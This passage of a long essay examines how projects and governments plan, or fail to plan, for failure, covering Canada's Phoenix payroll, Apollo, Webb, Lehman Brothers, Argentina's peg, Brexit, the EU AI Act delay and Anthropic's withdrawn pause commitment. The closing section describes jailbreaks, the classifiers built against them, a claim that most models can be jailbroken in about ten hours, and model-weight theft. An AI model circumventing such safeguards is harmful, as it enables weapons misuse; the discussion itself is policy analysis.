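- The replacement, called Dayforce, will cost more than $4.2 billion according to a preliminary estimate in the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). That figure leaves out important costs to the departments that have to switch.

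The backlog has shrunk but not disappeared. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports that 206,000 transactions were waiting in March 2026, 92,000 of them more than a year old.

Keeping the old system would not have prevented all of this expense, because Phoenix would still have needed repairs. The missing fallback was also not the only problem. The department's most senior official heard about the project only from the managers running it, who told him that everything was ready. The Auditor General of Canada (2018) wrote in a message accompanying that year's audit that the audit could show how the failure happened but not why. The department now blames the decision to change its software and staffing at the same time.

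Even so, a working fallback could have been expensive and still worthwhile. Suppose running both systems for another year would have cost $500 million, and officials had estimated a 20 percent chance of a $5.1 billion failure. The fallback would have been worth paying for if it prevented about half of that loss.

For Dayforce, the government instead plans to switch departments in stages and keep Phoenix running until all of them have moved. Its staff have compared the two systems' results for the same employees and pay periods. But running both systems is expensive, which still gives officials a reason to give up their fallback early. Partly because of that expense, the department cut three years from the schedule in January 2026. The Auditor General of Canada warned that this could leave less time to test Dayforce and clear the backlog.

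### When no backup is possible

On each Apollo landing, two astronauts depended on one engine to get from the Moon back to the spacecraft that would take them home. If it didn't start, nobody could reach them in time. A second engine would have added weight and more pipes and valves that could fail.

Engineers dealt with this by leaving out parts. The fuel and oxidiser ignited on contact, so the engine needed no ignition system, and pressurised helium pushed them into the chamber, so it needed no pumps. Its thrust and direction were fixed. The engineers duplicated some parts, such as the propellant valves.

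Engineers also set off small explosive charges inside the engine while it was running to see whether the flame would stay stable. The tests revealed a serious problem with the injector, the part that sprays propellant into the chamber. While the original manufacturer, Bell, worked on a solution, NASA paid another company, Rocketdyne, to develop a second injector, and in 1968 it chose Rocketdyne's version. NASA therefore had a fallback for the engine's most troublesome part during development, even though the astronauts would have no spare engine in flight.

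The ascent engine worked on all six Moon landings. Six successes don't prove that it was very safe, because an engine with a 10 percent chance of failure on each flight would work six times in a row 53 percent of the time. The many firings on the ground are better evidence. The engine's simplicity didn't remove every risk. Before leaving the Moon, the Apollo 11 crew found that the switch they needed to arm the engine had broken off, and Buzz Aldrin pushed it in with a felt-tip pen.

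The James Webb Space Telescope relied much more heavily on a single plan. Astronauts corrected the blurred images of its predecessor, Hubble, in 1993, but Webb observes from about 1.5 million kilometres away, where no astronaut can repair it. Webb was also too big to fit in any rocket without being folded, so it had to unfold itself in space. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, which are parts or steps that could each end or cripple the mission if they went wrong. Most of them involved the unfolding.

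When 344 items must all work, each one has to be extremely reliable. If each had a 99.9 percent chance of working and they failed independently, all 344 would work only 71 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of overall success would require each item to fail no more than about once in 6,700 attempts.

NASA got Webb to work by spending more time and money than planned. Early plans called for a launch around 2007 and a cost of roughly $1 billion. Webb launched in December 2021, after NASA and its partners had spent about $10 billion, and it unfolded successfully. In 2018, an independent review board attributed part of the delay to avoidable mistakes. For example, technicians had used the wrong solvent on valves, and fasteners had come loose from the sunshield cover. Tests and inspections caught these mistakes on the ground, and NASA could postpone the launch to fix them.

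Neither Webb nor Phoenix had a way to recover from failure, but only NASA could wait until failure was unlikely. Congress kept funding Webb, though a House committee voted to cancel it in 2011, and astronomers could keep using Hubble in the meantime. Phoenix's managers had neither extra money nor a dependable old system, so every month of delay looked dangerous.

A company that promises an AI pause without a plan for failure would be in a stronger position if it could wait in the same way. But it would have more trouble testing the pause than engineers had testing Apollo's engine, which they could fire repeatedly before anyone's life depended on it. Nobody can run a global pause hundreds of times to find its flaws. Companies can practise short stops, like OpenAI's in August 2026, but they can't learn from those how staff or investors would react to a two-year pause.

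### Trying several approaches at once

A project can also protect itself by pursuing several routes to the same goal. If each of n approaches has a probability p of success, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n approaches fail. If four approaches each have a 30 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent.

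The formula gives too high an answer if one event can make every approach fail. Suppose such an event has a 20 percent chance of happening. For each approach to keep its overall 30 percent chance of success, it must succeed 37.5 percent of the time when the event doesn't happen. The chance that at least one of four approaches works is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.625^4), or 68 percent. The table shows how quickly a shared cause of failure reduces the benefit of adding approaches.

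| Number of approaches | No shared cause of failure | 20% chance of a shared failure | 50% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 68% | 49% |
| 8 | 94% | 78% | 50% |

If a single failure would defeat every approach a project is using, adding more approaches with the same weakness can't raise the chance of success above the chance that the failure doesn't happen. Four Shuttles therefore gave the United States much less protection than two different kinds of rocket would have. Different kinds can still fail at the same time by bad luck, as the Shuttle and the Titan did in 1986.

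Running several approaches is expensive, and dividing a fixed budget between them makes each less likely to work. Four underfunded approaches are still more likely to produce at least one success than a single approach with a 30 percent chance, provided each has more than about an 8.5 percent chance and they fail independently. If a shared cause is likely to make them all fail, it may be better to spend the money on removing that cause.

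The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs at a cost of about $2 billion. Its leaders didn't know how to produce enough material for a bomb, so they pursued several methods of enriching uranium and also built reactors to make plutonium. They expected to use a gun-like device to set off either material. In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos found that this wouldn't work for the reactors' plutonium. A small group there had been studying another method, implosion, which uses explosives to compress the material. The laboratory reorganised around implosion, and the plutonium bomb worked a year later.

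In a 2011 study of the project, the management scholar Sylvain Lenfle argued that its leaders added approaches as they learned and combined them, rather than just starting several and picking a winner. None of the uranium plants could produce enough bomb-grade material in time on its own, so the managers built another plant, using a method they had earlier passed over, and fed partly enriched uranium from one plant into the next. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts each approach as a complete success or failure, even though three methods that each fall short may succeed together.

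Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, spread its risk more systematically. It backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies, and paid for large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. US regulators authorised two in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022. They never authorised the other two. If the government had chosen one of the six at random in the spring of 2020, it would have had an even chance of having a vaccine ready within a year.

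The six vaccines were spread across different companies and technologies, but they also shared some causes of failure. All of them trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein, so they might all have failed if that had been a poor target. Two were made in the same Baltimore factory, where ingredients for one contaminated the other in early 2021, and the manufacturer had to discard up to 15 million doses.

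Warp Speed also gave its alternatives to different teams, which may limit the loss of effort that Shin and Milkman measured. The government had six vaccines to fall back on, but most of the companies had only one, and each wanted its own to succeed. The competition between Bell and Rocketdyne worked similarly. But rival teams may try to undermine each other, as NASA did when it opposed the Air Force's rockets.

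Supporters of an AI pause could pursue a treaty, national laws and company promises at the same time. But a political backlash against AI regulation could stop all three, and so could one powerful country that refused to take part. By the arithmetic above, adding a fourth or fifth route with the same weaknesses would achieve little. Defences against dangerous models, however, don't depend on the same governments agreeing to stop.

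### Why famous projects can mislead

This sample of projects is skewed towards conspicuous successes and failures. People write about the Moon landings because they succeeded spectacularly, and governments seldom order inquiries into payroll systems that work.

Suppose that 100 projects go ahead without a fallback and 20 of them fail. If half of the failures become well known but only one in 20 of the successes does, the public hears of 10 failures and 4 successes. Judging by those 14, people would think that 71 percent of such projects fail, when the true figure is 20 percent. In a field where successes are more likely than failures to become well known, working without a fallback would look safer than it is.

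When a fallback works, people may also overlook its value, because the failure it prevented never happened. If Canada had kept its old payroll system and returned to it in the spring of 2016, Phoenix might now be a late software project that few people remember.

Projects with and without fallbacks are also hard to compare because they differ in other ways. Managers who give up a fallback to save money may also cut testing, as Phoenix's managers did. Someone who simply compared outcomes would then blame the missing fallback for some of the harm that poor testing caused. Engineers who know they can't have a fallback may instead test more than usual, as Apollo's engineers did, which would make going without one look harmless.

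A single case can show that a mechanism exists, even if it is rare. Officials told the January 2016 meeting that Canada lacked the money and staff to keep its old payroll system running, and they used this as a reason to launch Phoenix. This is direct evidence that losing a fallback can push people into acting too early. A company that paused AI development without enough savings could face the same pressure to restart before its safeguards were ready. Single cases can also disprove sweeping claims. Webb shows that a project can succeed with hundreds of single points of failure, and Phoenix shows that removing the alternative doesn't guarantee that people will make the main plan work.

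Neither these cases nor the much larger collection that Flyvbjerg and Sunstein used against Hirschman can show how often projects fail for lack of a fallback. A better study would cover every project of one kind, such as all replacements of government payroll systems over 30 years. Researchers would record before each launch whether the old system was still available, then follow both the failures and the successes. They would also have to allow for governments being more likely to keep a fallback for the projects that worried them most.

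## What happened when governments refused to plan for failure?

Canada gave up its old payroll system mainly to save money. Governments have also avoided planning for failure because they feared how people would react if they found out. Banks might expect a bailout, for example, or savers might rush to get their money out of a weak currency. Inquiries and published records let us compare what officials said in public with what they had prepared in private.

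### Lehman Brothers and "not one penny"

In March 2008, the US government helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. The Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion against assets that JPMorgan didn't want to take on alone. Investors then began to worry about Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank with heavy losses on property. By the second week of September, Lehman was running out of cash.

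Officials wanted other banks to pay this time. Their model was the 1998 rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that 14 banks and securities firms saved with $3.6 billion of their own money. Bankers would be less willing to do that again if they expected another government rescue like the one for Bear Stearns.

A bankruptcy court later appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, describes a draft plan that staff at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve's Wall Street branch, wrote on Wednesday 10 September. Officials would decide the most they were willing to lend to support a rescue, but would not tell the banks that they were willing to lend at all. In public, they would insist that no government money was available. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, confirmed to Valukas that this was a bargaining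 strategy. That Friday evening, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of the big Wall Street firms, "Not one penny will come from the Government."

Over the weekend the banks agreed to finance at least $20 billion of Lehman's unwanted assets, according to Valukas, while Baxter (2010), in *Too Big to Fail*, put the figure at about $30 billion. It's hard to know how much Paulson's refusal contributed to this. Christopher Cox, who ran the agency that regulated investment banks, recalled that most of the bankers probably took the refusal for a negotiating position and were surprised to learn that there really was no government money. Many of the banks also had their own reason to pay, because they stood to lose if Lehman collapsed.

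The rescue failed because Lehman had no buyer. Bank of America bought another investment bank, Merrill Lynch, instead, which left the British bank Barclays as the only candidate. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale was complete, but British rules required a shareholder vote first, and the British regulator wouldn't waive it. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, later said he had vetoed the deal because British taxpayers might have had to cover an American bank's losses. Paulson's tough stance had put pressure on Wall Street, but it gave British officials no reason to help.

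Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, told Valukas that the government would have lent money to a buyer. Officials therefore had a hidden fallback in case the banks offered too little, but it was useless without a buyer. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September.

### How ready was anyone for the bankruptcy?

Officials had started preparing in August. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, Federal Reserve official Patrick Parkinson wanted to find out which of Lehman's activities would do the most harm if it went bankrupt. The main thing regulators didn't know was who was on the other side of Lehman's derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. But New York Fed officials were very reluctant to ask for the documents because the request would send a "huge negative signal". They worried that even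 setting up an industry group to advise on a failure could "spook the market". Parkinson was still circulating a draft letter to Lehman in early September, and the bank failed before the letter could do any good.

The fear was reasonable because Lehman relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew, so a rumour that officials expected it to fail might have been enough to make it fail. Suppose one large firm in 20 is in serious trouble, and regulators urgently request documents from 90 percent of the troubled firms and 10 percent of the sound ones. A lender who hears of a request should raise its estimate of the chance that the firm is in trouble from 5 to 32 percent. If regulators asked every firm for the same documents every year, lenders would learn nothing from a request about whether a firm was in trouble.

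Lehman's managers avoided planning for bankruptcy for a similar reason. Fleming and Sarkar report in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* that the firm thought such planning would be a self-fulfilling prophecy. In August it decided against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, and it hired them only five days before filing. The sudden filing reportedly destroyed up to $75 billion of value, including $48 billion owed to Lehman on derivatives that it could otherwise have wound down. Fleming and Sarkar also mention an opposing view that Lehman lost little on its derivatives because courts later threw out some of the inflated claims against it.

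By the final weekend, the government did have a plan for Lehman's parent company to file for bankruptcy while its New York brokerage kept trading with loans from the Federal Reserve. This worked fairly well, and within days Barclays had bought much of the brokerage. The London brokerage had no such support, and New York Fed officials hadn't realised that it got all its cash from the parent company. The London brokerage went into administration, the British form of insolvency, and its clients couldn't access their positions. Asking more questions in August might have revealed the problem.

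The panic after Lehman's bankruptcy spread to money market funds and then to the short-term loans that industrial companies relied on. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke later said officials had never doubted the bankruptcy would be a calamity. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that officials had wrongly expected the damage to be manageable because investors had seen the failure coming. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, thought much of the crisis would have happened even if the government had saved Lehman.

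The day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. If letting Lehman fail had persuaded anyone that the government would refuse future bailouts, they now had good reason to think otherwise.

### Could the Federal Reserve have lent the money?

If the Federal Reserve had no legal way to save Lehman, the government's refusal was partly a statement of fact. The law allowed the Federal Reserve to make emergency loans to firms like Lehman if the loans were "secured to the satisfaction" of the lending reserve bank. Bernanke and Baxter maintained that Lehman didn't have enough collateral, the assets a borrower pledges in case it can't repay. Baxter added that the Federal Reserve had no power to offer the guarantee Barclays couldn't provide, because it would have been unsecured and unlimited.

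Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, disputes this. After allowing for overvalued property, he puts Lehman's assets at about $570 billion and its debts at about the same. Of that debt, $115 billion wasn't due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded repayment at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion, which it could have borrowed by pledging all its assets. In a more realistic case, Ball estimates that Lehman needed about $88 billion to keep going for weeks or months, and had at least $131 billion of assets eligible as collateral under an existing Federal Reserve lending programme.

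Ball found no sign in the records that officials discussed a legal barrier before the bankruptcy. Eight days after it, Bernanke told Congress that officials had declined to commit public money, and he didn't mention the law. He later said he regretted not being more straightforward on that occasion.

*The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply on the economics blog Money and Banking, points out that potential investors around the world had examined Lehman's books and none except Barclays wanted to buy. That suggests Lehman's assets were worth less than Ball assumes. In his extreme case, the collateral would cover the loan only if the assets lost no more than about 20 percent of their value. With the smaller loan of $88 billion, they could lose about a third.

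The Commission's conclusion was closer to Ball's. It found that officials had let Lehman fail for several reasons, including the lack of a buyer and worries about moral hazard and political reaction, and had given the legal explanation afterwards. Politics did affect the final day. On the Sunday morning, Paulson's chief of staff emailed that there would be no government money, adding "No way in hell Paulson could blink now". The refusal to provide money had begun partly as a bluff but had become hard to abandon, much as leaders in Fearon's model find it hard to back down from a public threat.

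### Living wills

In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires the largest financial firms to write resolution plans, or living wills. A firm must explain how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without public money or a wider panic, including where its subsidiaries would get cash, which businesses it could sell, and how it would keep essential services running. Regulators can reject a plan that isn't credible and, if the firm doesn't fix it, demand more capital or restrict its growth. In 2016, they rejected the plans of five large American banks.

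Many firms plan for only the parent company to fail. Suppose a banking group has assets of 1,000. Its subsidiaries owe 800 to depositors and trading partners, the parent owes 120 to long-term bondholders, and shareholders own the remaining 80. If the group loses 150, the shareholders lose their 80 and the bondholders lose 70. The bondholders become the new owners, with a stake of 50, while the subsidiaries stay open and can still pay everyone they owe.

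A resolution plan can make a promise of no bailouts more believable. Suppose a rescue would cost the government 50, including the risk that other banks become reckless, and a chaotic failure would cost 200. Bankers know the government will pay for the rescue, whatever it has promised. If a resolution plan cuts the cost of a failure to 30, letting the bank fail becomes the better choice. The bank's failure plan is therefore an endurance plan for a government that has promised no bailouts, because it makes the promise easier to keep.

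Living wills also deal with the problem that held back Parkinson. Every large firm has to write one, so planning for bankruptcy doesn't reveal that a firm is in trouble.

The main objection is that new ways of handling failure could make failure more common. A chapter in the Hoover Institution's *Making Failure Feasible* warns that if the new arrangements make financial firms more prone to runs, the extra crises could do more harm than the 2008 crisis did. For example, if a plan cuts the damage from each failure by 60 percent but makes failures two and a half times as common, the total damage stays the same. Critics also distrust a separate part of Dodd-Frank, which lets a government agency wind up a failing firm with temporary public funding. Money and Banking describes how President Trump ordered a review of that power over concern that the funding might encourage creditors and shareholders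 to take risks.

Officials also have to believe that a plan is safe to use in a crisis. Swiss regulators had a plan for winding up the bank Credit Suisse, but when it nearly collapsed in March 2023, the government instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, backed by large state guarantees. Officials feared that using the plan would set off a wider crisis. Preparing the plan had given Switzerland a second option, but it hadn't made it believable that the government would refuse to help a failing bank.

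### Argentina's dollar peg

By early 1991, prices in Argentina were rising by 27 percent a month, and earlier attempts to stop inflation had failed. Few people would have believed another government promise to stop printing money. In April 1991, a new law fixed the currency to the US dollar, at a rate that became one peso to the dollar when the government issued a new peso in 1992. The central bank had to hold foreign reserves against the money it created, so the government could no longer pay its bills by printing more. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004) describes the arrangement as designed to give credible assurances that it couldn't be reversed.

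Argentina's currency peg worked well at first. Inflation fell below 3 percent a month by May 1991 and below 10 percent a year by 1993, and the economy grew by an average of nearly 6 percent a year from 1991 to 1998. When a financial crisis in Mexico spread to Argentina in 1995, the government tightened its budget and kept the peg, which convinced many investors that it would last.

The peg's success also made it more expensive to leave, because people and companies borrowed in dollars. Under the peg, someone who earned 1,000 pesos a month and owed $50,000 owed 50 months' pay. At the exchange rate of late 2002, 3.4 pesos to the dollar, the same debt would have equaled 170 months' pay. After the collapse, the government converted many dollar bank loans into pesos, which moved much of the loss to the banks. The prospect of mass bankruptcies gave every government a strong reason not to devalue,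 which made the promise to keep the peg more believable.

Argentina lacked an endurance plan. It couldn't fight a recession by printing money or devaluing its currency, so it needed to keep public debt low enough to borrow in bad times. Instead, public debt rose from about 38 percent of national income at the end of 1997 to 62 percent four years later. From 1998, Argentina lost foreign investment, the dollar rose, and neighbouring Brazil devalued its currency. Argentine goods became too expensive, and the country went into a long recession. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that budget surpluses during the 1990s would have enabled the government to borrow to get through the recession.

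The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, had supported Argentina for most of the decade. After Brazil's devaluation in early 1999, IMF staff began to study ways out of the peg. They didn't raise the subject with the Argentine government or the IMF's Executive Board, partly because they thought a leak might start a run on the peso.

Whether that silence made sense depends on how likely the peg was to survive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collapse would do 100 units of damage without a plan and 70 with one, and that a leak of the plan would make a collapse certain.

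| Chance that the peg survives if nothing leaks | Expected loss without a plan | Expected loss with a plan that never leaks | Highest risk of a leak at which planning still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 11% |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 43% |
| 20% | 80 | 56 | 100% |

When the peg looked safe, even a modest risk of a leak could justify saying nothing about a fallback. By 2001, the peg was much less likely to survive and there was less left to protect, so the case for planning was far stronger.

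In January 2001, the IMF approved a large new loan to Argentina, and by September it had raised its total commitment to $22 billion. The Evaluation Office thought the January loan was a reasonable gamble, but that the critical mistake was having no exit strategy in case it failed. Argentine officials refused to discuss alternatives, and the IMF didn't insist. Its staff focused on which currency system Argentina should adopt next, without settling the question, and paid little attention to what the IMF itself would do if the rescue failed.

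Argentina's foreign reserves fell from about $25 billion to $15 billion during 2001. In December, the government limited access to bank deposits, the president resigned, and the country defaulted on its debt. The peso's peg to the dollar ended in January 2002. The economy shrank by 11 percent that year, and unemployment rose above 20 percent.

The government kept its promise to maintain the peg long after doing so had become ruinous, because abandoning it would have a huge cost. The country then paid that cost anyway. The evaluators thought that leaving the peg would have been very expensive at any time, but that delay made it worse and that some of the money spent defending the peg in 2001 could have softened the exit. They recommended that the IMF start each rescue with "stop-loss rules", criteria agreed in advance for deciding that a strategy has failed.

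### The British referendum

On 23 June 2016, Britain voted by 52 to 48 percent to leave the European Union. David Cameron's government had campaigned to stay. Before the vote, it said publicly that nobody was planning for a vote to leave, apart from limited work by the Treasury and the Bank of England on the immediate financial effects, as Foster (2016) reported in *Brexit*.

Unlike the American officials in 2008, the British government doesn't seem to have been hiding much. According to Civil Service World's *Lack of Whitehall Brexit planning "not an oversight"*, Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, defended the lack of planning as a conscious decision and argued that if departments had studied the consequences of leaving and their work had leaked, people would have seen it as "an unwarranted intervention" in the campaign. A plan for leaving smoothly could also have embarrassed ministers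 who were warning voters about the dangers.

But the refusal could achieve little. Few voters could have known or cared whether civil servants had drafted options, and the lack of them gave people who wanted to leave no reason to change their minds. Any votes it may have won for Remain were too few to change the result.

Four weeks after the vote, the Foreign Affairs Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Foreign Office, published *Equipping the Government for Brexit* (2016). The committee called the government's decision not to plan for a Leave vote "gross negligence" and found that it had worsened the uncertainty after the referendum, as the journalist Josh May (2016) reported in *UK Government 'negligent' for not preparing for Brexit, MPs say*. A second committee of MPs criticised the lack of planning in April 2017, according to IBTimes UK's *UK's handling of Brexit referendum 'increased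 public distrust' in government say MPs*. Supporters of leaving chaired both committees, so neither chair had much reason to soften criticism of Cameron. Neither committee could measure how much time the government lost by not planning, because the country was also changing prime minister.

The Bank of England had prepared fairly openly. In March 2016, it announced extra auctions at which banks could borrow pounds in the weeks around the referendum. On the morning after the vote, with the pound down sharply, its governor, Mark Carney, announced that the Bank could provide more than £250 billion through its normal lending. No major bank needed a rescue.

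Leave campaigners attacked Carney during the campaign for his warnings about the economy, not for the auctions. That counts against Hammond's fear that any preparation would look like interference. The comparison isn't exact, since a central bank's lending schedule interests the public much less than a Foreign Office plan for leaving the EU.

A similar problem came up in the negotiations that followed. Britain's new prime minister, Theresa May, insisted that no deal was better than a bad one. But according to The Independent, Crispin Blunt, chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government seemed to have done too little to prepare for no deal. In Nash's terms, May was threatening to walk away to a fallback that hardly existed yet. Better preparation could have made the threat more believable and no deal less harmful.

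### The EU's AI Act

The EU passed the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. From August 2026, companies would have to meet strict requirements for many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Companies could show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but the European bodies writing them were running late.

In early July 2025, nearly 50 heads of large European companies asked for a two-year delay to rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, in an open letter described in Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists, according to the *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). Regnier also ruled out a grace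 period or a pause, because the dates were part of the law.

The rest of the briefing gave reason to doubt how firm this position was. Regnier mentioned a simplification "omnibus", a package of amendments to existing laws, due later that year. A journalist pointed out that the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, had said the same week that a decision on a delay would come in August and depend on the standards. Regnier answered that the standards would be ready when they were ready. In September, according to Euronews's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025), another official told the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium", which left room for a partial one.

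On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier's refusal, the Commission proposed the omnibus, which included a delay to the high-risk duties. The omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. The duties for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay was meant to allow time to put standards, guidelines and national authorities in place first.

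Regnier's statement was narrowly accurate, because the Commission couldn't change the dates alone and other parts of the Act weren't postponed. The first duties for general-purpose models, for example, began in August 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the change as a broad pause. But the refusal was a poor guide to the dates that mattered to many companies.

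Suppose a company can spend €1 million to comply on time, or wait and lose €4 million if the deadline holds. It should prepare if it thinks the deadline has more than a 25 percent chance of holding. A company that believed Regnier in 2025 spent the money long before it had to, while a rival that expected a delay kept its €1 million for another 16 months. The early work will still be useful because the duties will still apply, but both companies have learned to take the next deadline less seriously. The consultancy Kreab argued in *Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back* that even talking about a delay so late had hurt the EU's credibility, and that it should have decided by early 2025.

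The law did include a fallback for late standards, allowing the Commission to write "common specifications" for companies to follow. The Commission could have kept the deadline by preparing these in time. Instead, its November proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with a latest possible date. This would have worked like a narrow escape clause, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates. If the standards are late again, companies will again have to guess whether the EU will keep to its dates.

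### What did refusing gain?

| Case | What officials refused in public | What existed behind the scenes | What the refusal may have gained | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | Public money for a rescue | A secret lending limit, and a late plan for the New York brokerage | Pledges of $20–30 billion, which went unused | Officials found it harder to change course |
| Argentina | Any exit from the peg | IMF studies of an exit | Stable prices and several years of growth | A later and more damaging collapse |
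| UK referendum | Planning for a Leave vote | Bank of England and Treasury work on financial markets | No leak during the campaign | A slower and more confused start |
| EU AI Act | A pause or grace period | A package of amendments in preparation | Some pressure on companies to prepare | Less trust in the next deadline |

Only Argentina gained much, and only its refusal was difficult to reverse. Savers could see that devaluing would ruin people with dollar debts, and the country needed their trust to bring down inflation. By contrast, the Commission could propose a delay a few months after ruling one out, and the Federal Reserve could have lent to a buyer for Lehman within hours.

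A leak was also more dangerous in some cases than in others. Lenders can bring down a bank by believing that it will fail, and savers can do the same to a currency, so officials had good reason to be discreet about Lehman and the peso. A leaked plan couldn't automatically make Britain vote to leave or delay a European law. An AI pause is more like these last two cases. A rival that learns a government has prepared pandemic defences may trust the pause a little less, but the news doesn't force anyone to resume training immediately.

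Where discretion matters, routine planning is safer than secret planning. If a regulator required every leading AI developer to file a yearly plan for surviving a two-year pause, no company would look hesitant for having one. The same rule could cover plans for limiting the damage if a pause failed.

Official inquiries draw attention to the failures, as with Canada's payroll system. In 2014, the British government also declined to plan for losing a referendum, that time on Scottish independence. Scotland voted to stay in the United Kingdom, and people soon forgot that the plans were missing.

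## What became of AI companies' promises to pause?

In 2023, the AI developer Anthropic adopted a policy in which it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, and to arrange its finances so that it could afford to stop. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before ever having to pause because of it. Anthropic published every version of the policy, and the employee who led the last big revision has explained in detail why he wanted it. The policy is therefore a good test of what happens to a promise that its maker finds too hard to keep.

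### The promise and the ways out of it

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous, and sorted those safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 dealt mainly with models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more.

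In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, these levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if Anthropic's models outgrew the company's ability to follow the safety procedures. GovAI also describes the early versions as committing Anthropic to pause.

The 2023 policy also included an endurance plan. Anthropic pledged to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause in training or a long delay before releasing a model. But the pledge didn't include a sum of money or a length of time, so a rival deciding whether to wait out a pause couldn't tell from it whether Anthropic could last two months or two years.

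In the October 2024 version, Anthropic made a smaller promise, to write and rehearse procedures for emergencies, including a pause in training. Rehearsals can prepare staff for a pause, but the company would still need money for salaries while it had nothing new to sell. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) contains neither pledge. Its changelog describes the most notable changes of October 2024 but omits the one about finances.

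Meanwhile, the exceptions became broader. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In a competitive industry, that is much more likely than such an emergency.

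METR's 2023 escape clause was more demanding. Most escape clauses make it easier to leave a commitment without embarrassment, but this one would have required a company to admit publicly that its work was dangerous. Under the terms quoted in Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a company that used the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe and that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe.

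Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. He is also married to the company's president, so he is not a neutral source, though some of what he reports is unflattering to Anthropic.

### What the promise achieved

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He mainly wanted the threat of missing a public target to make companies work harder on safety, and he thinks this happened in at least one case.

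That case involved jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make it hard for users to get help with chemical and biological weapons this way. Its researchers built filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which check what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky believes they prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

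Anthropic had to build the filters, and its engineers had to run them in the company's products without making those products too slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling Anthropic's models ran the same filters. All these people had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal and a senior officer responsible for it, only some teams would have done their share, leaving the defences weak. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

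Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts the result was worth much. In a reply to Karnofsky, he estimated that someone could still jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort, a tiny fraction of the time it would take to build a biological weapon, though he said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Even if he is right, the policy may have got Anthropic to do work it would otherwise have neglected. Karnofsky isn't sure that jailbreaks deserved so much of the company's attention.

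The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led staff to focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, which makes very large files harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that they neglected duller work that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal the weights. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the protections, Anthropic amended the policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company said the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That may be a good reason, but a company that expected to miss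 its target would also have had an incentive to make the change.

Most people understood the policy's next level of safeguards to require protection against hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

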